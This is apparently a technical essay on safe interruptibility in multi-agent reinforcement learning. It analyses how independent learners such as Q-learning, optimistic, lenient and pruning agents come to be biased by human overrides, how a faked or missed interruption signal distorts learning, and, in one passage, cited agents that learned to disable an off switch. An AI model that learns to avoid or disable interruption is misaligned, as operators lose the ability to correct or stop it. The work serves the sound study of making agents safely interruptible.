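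Neither the failed condition nor Theorem 3, which concerns a single update, shows that the conclusion fails. The Q-learner described earlier, whose step sizes depend on θ, also fails the one-step test but still converges to the right values. The fixed points show that the conclusion does fail here. Agent b plays 1 with probability at least θ whatever it prefers, so as θ rises to 1, a's average reward tends to 1 for playing 1 and to 0 for playing 0. Both agents are then certain to end up with opposite preferences.

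The remark is therefore correct for this game and this operator, provided that it refers to what the agents would play if left alone. Their actual play is little evidence for it, since the operator forces a mismatch and would do the same to joint-action learners. The remark does not hold for every operator, because one who forces both agents to play 1 teaches them to agree on 1.

### A learner that remembers only its best result

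Theorem 3 does not say that independent learners fail in every game. If each agent's reward depended only on its own action, interrupting one would not affect the other. Nor does it cover every learner without an interruption signal, since an agent that never updates passes the test trivially. A more useful exception comes from Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, which appeared sixteen years before Orseau and Armstrong's paper. Their algorithm, distributed Q-learning, is for teams in which all agents receive the same reward. It never lowers an estimate:

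Q(s, aᵢ) ← max { Q(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) }

The inner maximum is taken over the agent's own actions. The rule is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that the other agents will eventually cooperate, so any bad result comes from their exploration or unfinished learning.

If all estimates in the matching game start at 0, then the first time both agents choose the same action, whether 0 or 1, each raises its estimate for that action to 1. That estimate then never changes, whatever θ is.

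The two actions then look equally good, and the agents need a way to agree. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, describe the convention that Lauer and Riedmiller added: an agent changes its policy only when its present choice is no longer the best it knows. Since the agents share every reward, they all see a new best result on the same step, and each stores its own part of the joint action that produced it. They therefore settle on the first match they reach, and they agree when the interruptions stop. If they choose at random until the first match, reaching it takes 2 steps on average without interruptions and between 10 and 11 steps at θ = 0.9.

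Matignon and colleagues report a proof that distributed Q-learning finds optimal policies in deterministic cooperative Markov games. According to the textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the algorithm learns the same values in these games as a single central Q-learner would. Neither source discusses interruptions, but the result is easy to extend to them. In a deterministic game, a joint action in a given state always leads to the same reward and next state. Interruptions can change when the agents try that action but not what follows, so the limiting values are the same for every θ as long as all joint actions keep recurring. The agents must also record the actions they carried out, and their initial estimates must not be too high, because the update rule cannot correct an overestimate.

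The individual updates depend on θ. Suppose the agents have matched on 1 but not yet on 0. If a plays 0, its estimate for that action jumps from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 when θ = 0, 0.05 when θ = 0.5 and 0.01 when θ = 0.9, as in the proof of Theorem 3. Distributed Q-learning therefore fails the second condition.

The optimistic rule nevertheless has two of the three properties that El Mhamdi and colleagues derive from their definition. Interruptions do not prevent exploration if the schedule is slow enough, and they create no new fixed points. The rule leaves a value unchanged on average only if no possible outcome would raise it, and interruptions do not change which outcomes are possible while θ is below 1. The rule lacks the second property, which is that an agent learns the same thing from a given experience whatever the value of θ. The learned policy would also be optimal for the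 team if the interruptions stopped, which is close to what Orseau and Armstrong required of a single agent.

### Why chance rewards are a problem

In a variant of the game, matching on 1 still gives a reward of 1, but matching on 0 gives 3 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Matching on 0 therefore averages 0.6, so the agents should play 1. But after one lucky match on 0, both optimistic learners value it at 3 and play it from then on, averaging 0.6 per step instead of 1. The limiting values, 3 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, are still the same for every θ, but the random reward makes the value for action 0 too high.

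In the two-car example, an optimistic car for Bob would keep its distance however often Adam brakes, because its best result from doing so is 1, compared with 0.7 from following closely. But optimism could be dangerous if the designers left out the penalty for following closely and relied on the car to learn from occasional collisions on ice it cannot detect. The car would learn from its results on dry days and ignore the crashes.

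Matignon and colleagues measured the effect of chance in the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced. Two agents have three actions each. The best joint action gives a reward of 11, but an agent that chooses its half of that pair while the other chooses at random averages −6.33, because one of the possible mismatches gives −30. A safer action averages 1.67 against the same random partner. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended at the best joint action. A dash means the survey lists no result.

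| Learner | No chance | Partly random rewards | Fully random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 |

The last two learners are compromises between optimism and averaging. Matignon and colleagues tuned each learner's exploration separately and interrupted none of them, so the scores measure how well the compromises handle noise and are not direct evidence about interruptions.

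### Partly optimistic learners under interruption

Hysteretic Q-learning has two learning rates, a higher one for good surprises and a lower one for bad. If an action earns 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the higher rate is ten times the lower, the estimate settles at

10p / (10p + 1 − p)

This is above p but still rises with p. In the interrupted matching game at θ = 0.9, agent a would value playing 0 at 0.50 and playing 1 at 0.99, so it would still prefer 1 and the agents would still have opposite preferences. The threshold for θ stays at 4/9.

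Hysteresis helps more if one match is better than the other. Suppose matching on 0 gives a reward of 2 and matching on 1 gives a reward of 1, with the same operator. Two ordinary Q-learners that have settled on 0 abandon it once θ passes 0.63, because agent a then does better by playing 1. Hysteretic learners keep playing 0 until θ reaches about 0.90. Since θ has to rise to 1, they also abandon 0 eventually, so hysteresis delays the switch but adds little safety.

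Lenient learners start out optimistic and gradually turn into averagers. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, explain that agents should forgive their partners' early mistakes and later rely on averages so that lucky rewards do not mislead them. In their tests, their lenient algorithm was among the best performers more often than any competitor. This timing is unfortunate for interruptions, however, because leniency fades during training while θ rises, so the agents stop forgiving bad results just as their partners become most likely to obey the operator.

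The way leniency fades makes the problem worse. In the usual design, each action has a temperature T that falls every time the agent takes it, and the agent ignores a bad result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. Suppose K = 1, T starts at 5, and each use lowers it by 1 per cent. After 500 steps at θ = 0.9 with the opposite preferences described above, agent a has played action 0 about 455 times and action 1 about 45 times. It then ignores 5 per cent of bad results from action 0, but 96 per cent of those from action 1. Agent a has therefore become less lenient toward the action that the operator forces on it, which is also the action that the operator's other interruptions make look bad.

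Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) was the most robust to noise in the survey. It keeps both the average and the best result for each action, and gives the best result more weight if it occurs often. At θ = 0.9, a match on 0 is rare, so the best result for playing 0 gets little weight. The algorithm rates playing 0 at about 0.17 and playing 1 at about 0.99.

*Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2004) takes a different approach, with a convergence proof that covers random rewards. As Matignon and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps numbered lists of values, and all agents pick the same number on each step. The number then stands for a joint action, although no agent sees what the others do. An interruption would break the link between the number and the joint action. If number 3 means that both agents play 0 and the operator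 makes b play 1, a records the resulting reward of 0 under number 3. With an attempted interruption at every step, the recorded value would settle at 1 − θ instead of 1. The lists also become impractically long in games with many states.

More recent work applies optimism to neural networks, but these limits remain. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) notes that the deep versions of hysteretic and lenient learning can still settle on a poor joint policy. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its decentralized method for deterministic transitions. In that method, each agent rates its actions by averaging over what the others did in sampled runs, so frequent interruptions would presumably affect the ratings. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Ideal Independent Q-learning, which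 instead models how the state would change if all agents acted optimally. That is the right target for an interrupted team, but whether agents could learn it from interrupted experience is an open question.

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the method closest to the 2000 algorithm. Its optimistic estimates never fall, and on average they approach the highest return as long as the partner's matching action has some positive probability c. Interruptions that reduce c slow learning but don't change the limit. In the proof of Theorem 3, c is 0.1 when θ = 0 and 0.01 when θ = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate gets halfway to its limit after about 69 tries in the first case and about 693 in the second.

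### Two explanations for the same rewards

El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude in the conference version of their paper that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that do not communicate. Distributed Q-learning is a partial counterexample, since its agents learn the right policy in deterministic teams without communicating during learning. When rewards are random, however, there is good reason to agree with El Mhamdi and colleagues.

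In the earlier game, where matching on 0 gives a reward of 2 and matching on 1 gives 1, suppose b prefers 0 but the operator makes it play 1, with θ fixed at 0.9. Agent a then earns 2 on 9 per cent of the steps on which it plays 0, and 1 on 91 per cent of the steps on which it plays 1. If the interruptions stopped, a should play 0. But if a were alone with two slot machines, one paying 2 with probability 0.09 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.91, it should choose the second, which pays 0.91 on average, against 0.18 for the first.

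Agent a sees the same distribution of rewards in both cases, so no rule that uses only a's own actions and rewards can be right in both. Ordinary Q-learning gets the slot machines right and the interrupted partner wrong, and distributed Q-learning does the reverse. To be right in both, agent a would need more information, such as b's actions or a signal that b was interrupted.

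## Pruning interrupted experience when agents receive a signal

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose giving independent learners a signal, Θ, at the end of each step, before the learners update their Q-values. Θ is 1 if at least one agent was interrupted and 0 otherwise. Whenever Θ is 1, all the agents skip the update, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call pruning. A pruning agent never learns from the interrupted step, so it has nothing to delete, although El Mhamdi described pruning to Brouet as a "forgetting" mechanism that deletes bits of a machine's memory.

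The signal Θ depends on what the agents did, not on what the operator asked for. If an operator calls for an interruption and the agent disobeys, Θ is 0 and the agents keep the step. In a state where an operator always calls for interruptions, the agents can learn only from such steps. If they always obeyed (θ = 1), as *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) assumes for drones, they would learn nothing in that state.

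### Why the kept steps do not depend on θ

Theorem 4 states that independent learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they prune interrupted experience, use a neutral learning rule and have an exploration rate compatible with interruptions. The conference paper only sketches the proof, but an earlier version, *Can AIs Learn to Avoid Human Interruption?* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), gives it in full, using two lemmas.

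Lemma 2 states that once we know the state and the joint action, the reward and the next state don't help us infer whether anyone was interrupted. Given the same information, knowing whether anyone was interrupted also doesn't help us predict the reward or the next state, and the proof of Theorem 2 relied on this.

Lemma 1 applies this to an agent that knows only its own action. Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ in state s, and write Q for everyone's current Q-values. On the kept steps, the probability of a reward r and next state s′ is

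P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, Q, Θ = 0) = Σ P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × P(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ, Q, Θ = 0)

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions. Lemma 2 allows us to leave Θ out of the first factor.

The proof depends on the second factor. Over all steps, the other agents follow a mixture of their own policies and the interruption policies, in proportions set by θ. But when Θ is 0, nobody was interrupted, so every other agent followed its own policy. The second factor is then the product of the probabilities πⱼ(aⱼ | s), just as in a game without interruptions. It therefore does not depend on θ, even though θ affects how often Θ is 0.

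El Mhamdi and colleagues state this equality in the last line of their proof without explaining it. It holds because whether an agent obeys does not depend on which action it would otherwise have chosen. (Interruptions triggered by actions or outcomes can break this link.)

A conference reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues thought that the proof of Lemma 1 had a gap. At one point, the proof takes the probability that nobody was interrupted outside a sum over joint actions. The reviewer objected that this probability depends on the joint action and has to stay inside. The matching game shows when that would be true. Suppose an operator tries to make b play 1 at every step with θ = 0.9, nobody interrupts a, and b prefers 1 and explores with ε = 0.2. There are two ways to calculate how often b plays 0 without being interrupted:

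- b plays 0 on 1 per cent of steps and is never interrupted on those steps, which gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.
- b is uninterrupted on 10 per cent of steps and plays 0 on a tenth of those, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

In the first calculation, the probability of no interruption does depend on b's action. It is 1 if b plays 0 and only 1/11 if b plays 1, so the reviewer would be right. The proof in the earlier version of the paper uses the second calculation, in which the probability of no interruption is 0.1 whatever b plays, so it can go outside the sum. (The proof also leaves the Q-values out of this probability, although an agent's preferences affect how likely it is that an operator forced its action. This is harmless because the same probability appears in a numerator and a denominator and cancels.)

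The rest of the proof of Theorem 4 resembles that of Theorem 2. A neutral rule's formula does not contain θ, and by Lemma 1 the outcomes on kept steps do not depend on θ either, so the second condition holds. The agents must also keep exploring, and joint actions forced by an operator do not help, because the agents discard those steps. The proof of Theorem 1 already excludes them, since it counts only steps on which every agent disobeys and explores. The corrected schedules are based on the same count, so they work with pruning too.

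The second condition has to be read as applying only to the kept steps. An agent's Q-values don't change on a discarded step, and θ affects how often steps are discarded, so pruning would violate the condition if discarded steps counted. The definition avoids this by letting the agents learn from a processed version of the record.

### The matching game with pruning

Suppose agents a and b both prefer action 1 throughout and explore with ε = 0.2, while the operator tries to make a play 0 and b play 1 at every step. The table shows how often, on average, a plays 0 in 10,000 steps, and how often b also plays 0 in those cases.

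| θ | All steps: a plays 0 | b matches | Kept steps: a plays 0 | b matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 275 (5%) | 250 | 25 (10%) |
| 0.9 | 9,100 | 91 (1%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Over all steps, the average reward for playing 0 falls as θ rises. Over the steps kept after pruning, it is 0.1 for every θ, so agent a learns the same value regardless of θ, but more slowly when θ is high.

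Pruning also restores the stable outcomes of the original game. If the agents agree on 1, each sees the other play 1 on 90 per cent of the kept steps and continues to prefer it. If they prefer opposite actions, each sees the other mostly play the action it does not prefer itself, so at least one switches. The operator can still force mismatches, but only during interruptions.

Pruning also solves the two-car example. Bob's car discards every step on which Adam brakes, so it learns the correct values for a road without interruptions and keeps its distance. Adam can then brake when he needs to. If he brakes often enough, the car gets less reward than it could by tailgating, just as the warehouse robot got less reward by going out in the rain.

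### How much experience the agents lose

The agents keep a step only if no agent was interrupted. If operators interrupt each agent independently with probability 0.9, two agents keep 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of steps. Five agents keep 0.001 per cent, so they need 100 million steps to collect 1,000 they can learn from. Maurer's claim that the number of robots does not matter is true of the theorem, but it doesn't account for the extra steps that larger groups need.

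The kept share continues to fall as θ rises. At θ = 0.99, two agents who face interruptions at every step keep one step in 10,000. The slow schedules from Theorem 1 limit the damage. With the 2m-th roots and both constants equal to 1, the probability of keeping the nth visit to a state is

(1 − θ)^m = 1/√n

This does not depend on the number of agents, because θ rises more slowly in larger groups. Over a million visits, the agents keep about 2,000 steps. With the other repair, which uses a logarithm in θ, they keep about 79,000 but disobey more often.

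Pruning keeps the rarest and most informative steps in this worst case. If interruptions always force agents into the actions they prefer, a joint action that all the agents disfavour can occur only when none of them is interrupted, so the agents keep every such trial. Most of the discarded steps repeat joint actions the agents have already tried many times.

Interruptions are probably much less frequent in normal use, but large groups still lose a lot of data. Suppose passengers override each car on 1 per cent of steps, independently of one another. A group of 100 cars keeps 37 per cent of its steps, while a group of 1,000 keeps about one in 23,000. In the larger group, most discarded steps would involve an override too far away to affect the car discarding them. A practical signal would have to cover only agents close enough to interact. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not consider such a signal,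 and their proof would need the extra assumption that distant agents don't affect one another.

### Keeping an agent's own interruptions

Another conference reviewer wrote that pruning "seems overly strong". A milder rule also works for Q-learners. An agent can keep the steps on which it alone was interrupted and discard only those on which another agent was interrupted.

The reasoning is the same as for Lemma 1. On the steps agent i keeps, the other agents must have followed their own policies, which they did if none of them was interrupted. All agents choose simultaneously, so an operator who forces agent i to take an action does not change what the others do on that step. Agent i's own interruptions affect only which of its Q-values it updates. This is harmless for Q-learning as long as the agent records the action it carried out, as Orseau and Armstrong showed for a single learner. With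 only one agent, the milder rule discards nothing and reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

At θ = 0.9, in the same matching game, b is uninterrupted on 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. Agent a plays 0 on 910 of these, and b matches it on 91, or 10 per cent. The estimate is as accurate as under full pruning, but it uses 910 observations instead of 10.

With m agents, each keeps a share (1 − θ)^(m−1) of the steps if operators try to interrupt all of them all the time. When θ is 0.9, this is ten times the share kept under full pruning, however many agents there are. Each agent keeps 10 per cent of steps in a group of two and 0.01 per cent in a group of five, so the milder rule helps small groups most. It also lets Adam's car learn from his braking, for instance how well it slows down on snow.

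The milder rule needs a more detailed signal that shows each agent whether any of the *others* was interrupted. If a has just been interrupted, the common signal Θ is 1 whether or not b was interrupted too, so a cannot tell whether to keep the step. A list with one entry per agent would be enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues write the signal this way in the earlier version of their paper, although their pruning rule uses only whether any agent was interrupted.

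Full pruning does have one advantage over the milder rule. In a game with one state and a constant exploration rate, it prevents an operator from steering the agents towards a particular equilibrium, because the kept steps have exactly the same distribution as a run without interruptions. Suppose all Q-values in the matching game start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and an operator forces only a to play 1 for ten steps while b chooses at random. Neither agent learns anything under full pruning, but under the milder rule a's estimate for playing 1 rises to about 0.33 on average, while its estimate for playing 0 stays at 0. Agent a will then probably play 1 when the operator leaves, and b will probably learn to do the same. With several states, even full pruning leaves the operator some influence, because interruptions affect which states the agents visit.

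The reviewer also asked whether agents could benefit from learning θ or sharing a model of the interruptions. In principle, this could allow them to use every step. Suppose a receives no signal but knows that the operator makes b play 1 with probability 0.9, and that a mismatch earns 0. Over all steps, a finds that playing 0 earns 0.01 on average. It can then solve

0.01 = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × v

to obtain v = 0.1, the correct value without interruptions.

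However, the calculation requires agent a's average reward when agent b is forced to play 1, which a cannot measure separately without a signal. The calculation also divides by 1 − θ, which magnifies errors. At θ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the average becomes an error of 0.1 in v. Because the formula contains θ, the learning rule is also no longer neutral, so Theorem 4 does not apply.

### Missed interruptions and false alarms

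The theorem assumes that the signal is always correct. Suppose agent a uses the milder rule and has one partner, b, who is interrupted on 90 per cent of steps, and that the signal misses 5 per cent of these interruptions. Agent a then keeps the 10 per cent of steps on which b was uninterrupted, plus 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent on which b was interrupted without a's knowledge. The contaminated share of the kept data is

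0.045 / (0.1 + 0.045) ≈ 31 per cent

A 5 per cent error rate has such a large effect because there are nine times as many interrupted steps as uninterrupted ones. The share of kept steps that were interrupted rises with θ, from about 5 per cent at θ = 0.5 to 83 per cent at θ = 0.99. It also rises with the number of partners. If four partners are each interrupted independently on 90 per cent of steps, and each has its own signal that misses 5 per cent of interruptions, about 77 per cent of the kept steps involve at least one undetected interruption.

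In the matching game, suppose both agents prefer 0 and the operator tries to make b play 1 at every step. With 31 per cent contamination, agent a values playing 0 at 0.62 and playing 1 at 0.38, so it still prefers 0. It switches to 1 once contamination exceeds 4/9, when θ passes about 0.94. Without any signal, it would switch when θ passed 0.44. Because θ has to rise towards 1, the faulty signal delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

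Preventing the failure in the long run requires a signal that becomes more reliable as the agents become more obedient. At θ = 0.99, the signal can miss no more than about one interruption in 900 if contamination is to stay below 10 per cent. For contamination to disappear eventually, the miss rate has to fall faster than 1 − θ.

False alarms are much less serious than missed interruptions. If the signal wrongly marks a random 5 per cent of uninterrupted steps as interrupted, the agents lose 5 per cent of their usable data, but the remaining steps are still representative. Designers should therefore prefer a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm to one that sometimes misses an interruption, provided that the false alarms do not depend on what happened during the step.

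### Who sends the signal

El Mhamdi and colleagues consider the signal a realistic assumption because agents already receive rewards and observations from their environment, which could deliver the signal too. This is reasonable for a simulation, or for a factory where a central system controls all the robots. Public roads have no such system, so although Adam's car can detect that he has taken over, Bob's car needs another way to get that information.

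Adam's car would have to send a separate message when Adam overrides it, because its brake lights also come on when the car brakes by itself. If Bob's car discarded every step on which it saw brake lights, it would also discard the ordinary braking it should learn from. Bob's car would also have to understand the message, even if different companies had built the two cars.

The reviewer who raised the problem of different brands suggested discussing it in the paper's conclusion. The earlier version's conclusion does not mention communication, but the published one states that the cars would need "global norms of communications". The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations could set such norms. In June 2026, it adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News'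 *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

A standard would also have to prevent people from tampering with the signal. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe their systems as resilient to hostile operators, but for independent learners that resilience depends on an accurate signal. If a hostile Adam could switch off his car's message, he could teach Bob's car to tailgate as before. Sending false messages would take even less effort, since he could make Bob's car discard any steps he did not want it to learn from.

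El Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that safe interruptibility is achievable without any communication, yet their conclusion recommends their definition for systems "that do not communicate". The two statements are compatible if the second refers to agents that do not share their actions, Q-values or plans. Full pruning needs only one bit per step, which can come from a source other than an agent. In a warehouse, for example, the remote control that stops one robot could also signal all the others.

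## Interruptions that depend on actions or outcomes

Pruning gives unbiased data only if the decision to interrupt is unrelated to what the discarded step would have shown. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias. They refer to a small single-agent example, which El Mhamdi and colleagues also cite.

### Deleting whole episodes

The agent chooses between a safe action worth γ/2 and a gamble. The gamble leads to a state from which half of the episodes reach a good state and earn 2/3, while the other half reach a bad state and earn nothing. The average is 1/3, discounted once, so the gamble is worth γ/3 and the agent should choose the safe action.

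If an operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters the bad state, and the agent deletes the whole episode from its records, only the gambles that reached the good state remain. The gamble appears to earn 2/3 every time, so the agent values it at 2γ/3 and prefers it to the safe action. As a result, the agent earns a third less than it could, and the operator has to interrupt half of all episodes instead of none.

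This can happen even if the agent sometimes disobeys. If it obeys with a fixed probability θ, the good state accounts for 1/(2 − θ) of the surviving gambles, and the gamble looks better once θ exceeds 2/3.

This does not contradict the pruning theorem. El Mhamdi and colleagues evaluate the initiation function before the agent chooses its action, so an interruption can depend on the state but not on the action or its result. The interruption in the bad state depends only on the state. The bias arises because the agent also deletes the earlier steps of the episode, and whether it deletes the step after the gamble depends on where that step led. A pruning agent would discard only the interrupted step, the one in the bad state. It would keep the step before and so learn that half of its gambles end badly.

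El Mhamdi and colleagues explain in their appendix that if interruptions were unrestricted, an operator could mark every step that leads to a certain state as interrupted, and the agents would come to believe that they could never reach that state. They say that Lemma 2 prevents this by making interruptions independent of the outcome once the state and joint action are known. Lemma 2 does prevent the problem for interruptions triggered by outcomes, but it does not protect independent learners from interruptions triggered by actions.

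### A filter that reacts to the action

Many overrides react to what an agent is about to do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes an automatic "shield" that monitors a learner's actions and corrects an action only if it would violate a safety rule. Similarly, a passenger might grab the wheel because the car has started to turn the wrong way.

Suppose such a filter intervenes in the matching game only when b is about to play 0, instructing it to play 1 instead. Agent b obeys with probability θ. In this version of the game, b always earns 1 for playing 0, so it keeps preferring 0. With ε = 0.2, it is about to play 0 on 90 per cent of steps. Agent a still earns 1 for a match, and it prunes every step on which the filter intervened. The table shows how often a sees b play 0.

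| θ | All steps | Kept steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.9% | 8% |

As θ approaches 1, the kept steps show b playing 1 almost every time. Agent a learns that playing 1 is worth nearly 1, although without the filter it would be worth 0.1. Pruning only raises the value of θ above which a makes this mistake and switches to 1, from 4/9 to 8/9. If someone then removes the filter, the agents match on 18 per cent of steps, although they could match on 82 per cent.

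The proof of Lemma 1 fails at its last equality, which assumes that on the kept steps the other agents act just as they would if θ were 0. Here the probability that b plays 0 should be 0.9, but on the kept steps it is

0.9 (1 − θ) / (1 − 0.9θ)

Lemma 2 still holds because the outcome depends only on the actions the agents carried out, so something else must rule this case out.

The filter distorts a's estimates but not b's, because a behaves normally whenever b gets to play 0. In general, an interruption can depend on the learner's own action without distorting what that learner infers from the kept steps. In the numerical version of the two-car example, pruning worked because Adam's braking depended on what Bob's car did and not on what Adam's own car was about to do. Joint-action learners that see the actions carried out are also safe, because they keep a separate value for each combination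 of actions.

A filter that prevents collisions reacts to the combination of intended actions, which can reproduce the problem of the deleted episodes. Suppose two robots, a and b, can each enter a doorway or wait. Waiting earns 0.5 and entering alone earns 1, but each loses 5 if both enter. If b enters half the time, entering is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 to a. Now suppose a filter holds b back when both are about to enter, and the robots prune the interrupted steps. At θ = 0.99, entering appears to be worth 0.94 to a, so a prefers to enter. If b learns in the same way, both come to prefer entering, and the filter has to intervene on most steps. With ε = 0.2, both would enter on 81 per cent of steps if the filter were switched off.

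### What a repair has to know

Statisticians distinguish between data that are missing for reasons visible in the rest of the record and data missing because of their own values. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to records of states, actions and rewards that break off early. They prove that standard estimates of a policy's value can be biased in the second case but not in the first. In their example, people rate only films they enjoy, so comedy and horror both appear to get top marks.

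The distinction disappears if the state and action completely determine the outcome, because the missing values are then the same as the recorded ones. This is the case for a joint-action learner in a deterministic game, but not for an independent learner in the same game, because its outcomes also depend on what the other agents do.

Wang and colleagues correct the bias by giving each recorded step a weight of one divided by the probability that it would be recorded. This also works for the filter. At θ = 0.9, b is about to play 0 on 900 of every 1,000 steps. The filter blocks 810 of these, so a keeps 90 steps on which b played 0 and 100 on which it played 1. The first group had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so each of its steps counts ten times:

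90 × 10 / (90 × 10 + 100) = 0.9

This is the correct frequency, but to calculate it a needs the survival probability of every kept step, which depends on θ, the filter's rule and what b did. The filter could send this probability with the interruption signal, but the learning rule would then no longer be neutral. At θ = 0.99, each surviving 0 would also count a hundred times, so a few lucky or unlucky steps could dominate the estimate. At θ = 1, no such steps would survive to be weighted.

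Agent a cannot detect the problem from its rewards, because at θ = 0.99 the kept steps look as if they came from an unfiltered partner that prefers 1. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, for missing data in general, only knowledge of the context can show which kind of gap a record has.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses later states as indirect evidence about unrecorded rewards, which avoids having to model why the rewards are missing. This might help if an operator deletes steps after seeing how they turned out, provided that the agent can still see what happened next. It would not help with the filter. When the filter makes b play 1, there is no reward for b playing 0 to recover, because b never played 0, and the next state also results from the forced action.

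Another possible fix is to record what an agent intended to do. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse the effect of this for a single agent, with overrides that can depend on the state and the agent's entire policy. They prove that Q-learning still converges to the optimal values for the task without overrides if it records the action carried out and keeps trying every action in every state. A single Q-learner therefore doesn't need pruning, even if the overrides react to its choices. But ε-greedy choice no longer guarantees enough exploration, since the overrides could block the same action every time.

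If the log contains the intended action instead, the override becomes part of the task and the agent learns to take it into account. Designers sometimes want this. Langlois and Everitt tested agents in a small grid where drinking whisky earns a little reward but makes later moves partly random. Q-learning with the usual log drank the whisky because it ignored how the whisky would affect its actions. The algorithms that avoided the whisky also learned to disable an off switch in another grid. Designers therefore have to choose what to log based on which changes to its behaviour an agent should ignore.

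With two agents, a needs to know both the action b intended and the action b carried out. Suppose a plays 0 and b intends to play 0, but the filter makes b play 1. If a recorded the resulting reward of 0 under b's intended action, it would wrongly learn that they earn nothing when both play 0. Agent a should use the action b carried out to learn what each combination is worth, and the intended action to learn how often b would choose 0 without interruptions. If that frequency is 0.9, a can value playing 0 at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Counting intended actions would also stop interruptions from directly distorting the counts that Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners use for their predictions. But an agent that has all this information is no longer an independent learner.

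### Learning from whole trajectories

Q-learning can discard a single step because each update uses only one action, its reward and the next state. Monte Carlo methods value an action by summing all the discounted rewards that follow it in an episode, so a missing step can make the sum wrong. Suppose an episode has rewards of 0, 0 and 10, with γ = 0.9. The first action is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the agent removes the middle step and joins the steps on either side, it calculates 9. If it stops counting at the gap, it calculates 0.

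Deleting the entire episode brings back the bias from the first example and wastes data. If an operator interrupts an agent on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time, 37 per cent of 100-step episodes are kept. With five such agents, less than 1 per cent are. Åslund and colleagues consider how to build a safe version of Sarsa(λ), which passes each reward back to many earlier steps. They suggest starting with tasks of fixed length, where it would be feasible to erase the effects of interrupted trials. They may have overlooked the bias this would cause if interruptions are more common after some actions than others, since erasing whole trials would then distort the values of those actions.

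The alternative is to keep every episode and reweight it. The standard method, described in lecture slides from McGill University (2022), multiplies each episode's total reward by the episode's probability under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy the agent followed. This works only if the agent sometimes takes every action that the evaluated policy might take.

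Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that this can fail as θ rises, even if every possible episode keeps recurring. In his counterexample, each episode ends with a choice between losing 1 and losing 3. The agent's own policy chooses each half the time, so the correct value is −2. An operator always tries to force the larger loss. In episode n, the agent disobeys and follows its own policy with probability 1/(n log n), so the probability that it loses only 1 is 1/(2n log n). These probabilities sum to infinity, so such episodes never stop occurring, but each gets a weight of n log n.

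After a million episodes, the ordinary ones contribute about −1.5 to the average. A single episode with the smaller loss then adds about −13.8, and the estimate falls to −15 or lower. A variant that divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes jumps to about −1.1 and then drifts back towards −3, so neither estimate settles at −2.

Armstrong proves that both versions converge if θ rises only as 1 − 1/log n. At that rate, the agent would obey 93 per cent of interruptions after a million episodes. Orseau and Armstrong's faster schedule for Q-learning reaches 99.9 per cent after a million visits to a state, but Armstrong's convergence theorem does not cover it. Estimates can also be very erratic when θ is fixed. The weights multiply each time an episode repeats a loop, and in one of Armstrong's examples the variance is infinite.

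Reweighting also requires care if interruptions depend on one another. Armstrong considers an operator who interrupts the agent in exactly one of two consecutive states, chosen at random. Each state offers a reward of 1, but the agent never collects both in the same episode, so a Monte Carlo learner values the first rewarded action at 1, although the action would be worth 2 without interruptions. (Armstrong gives 3/2, which is the value of the starting state.) Q-learning would learn the correct value, because it can learn the two rewards in different episodes and add them.

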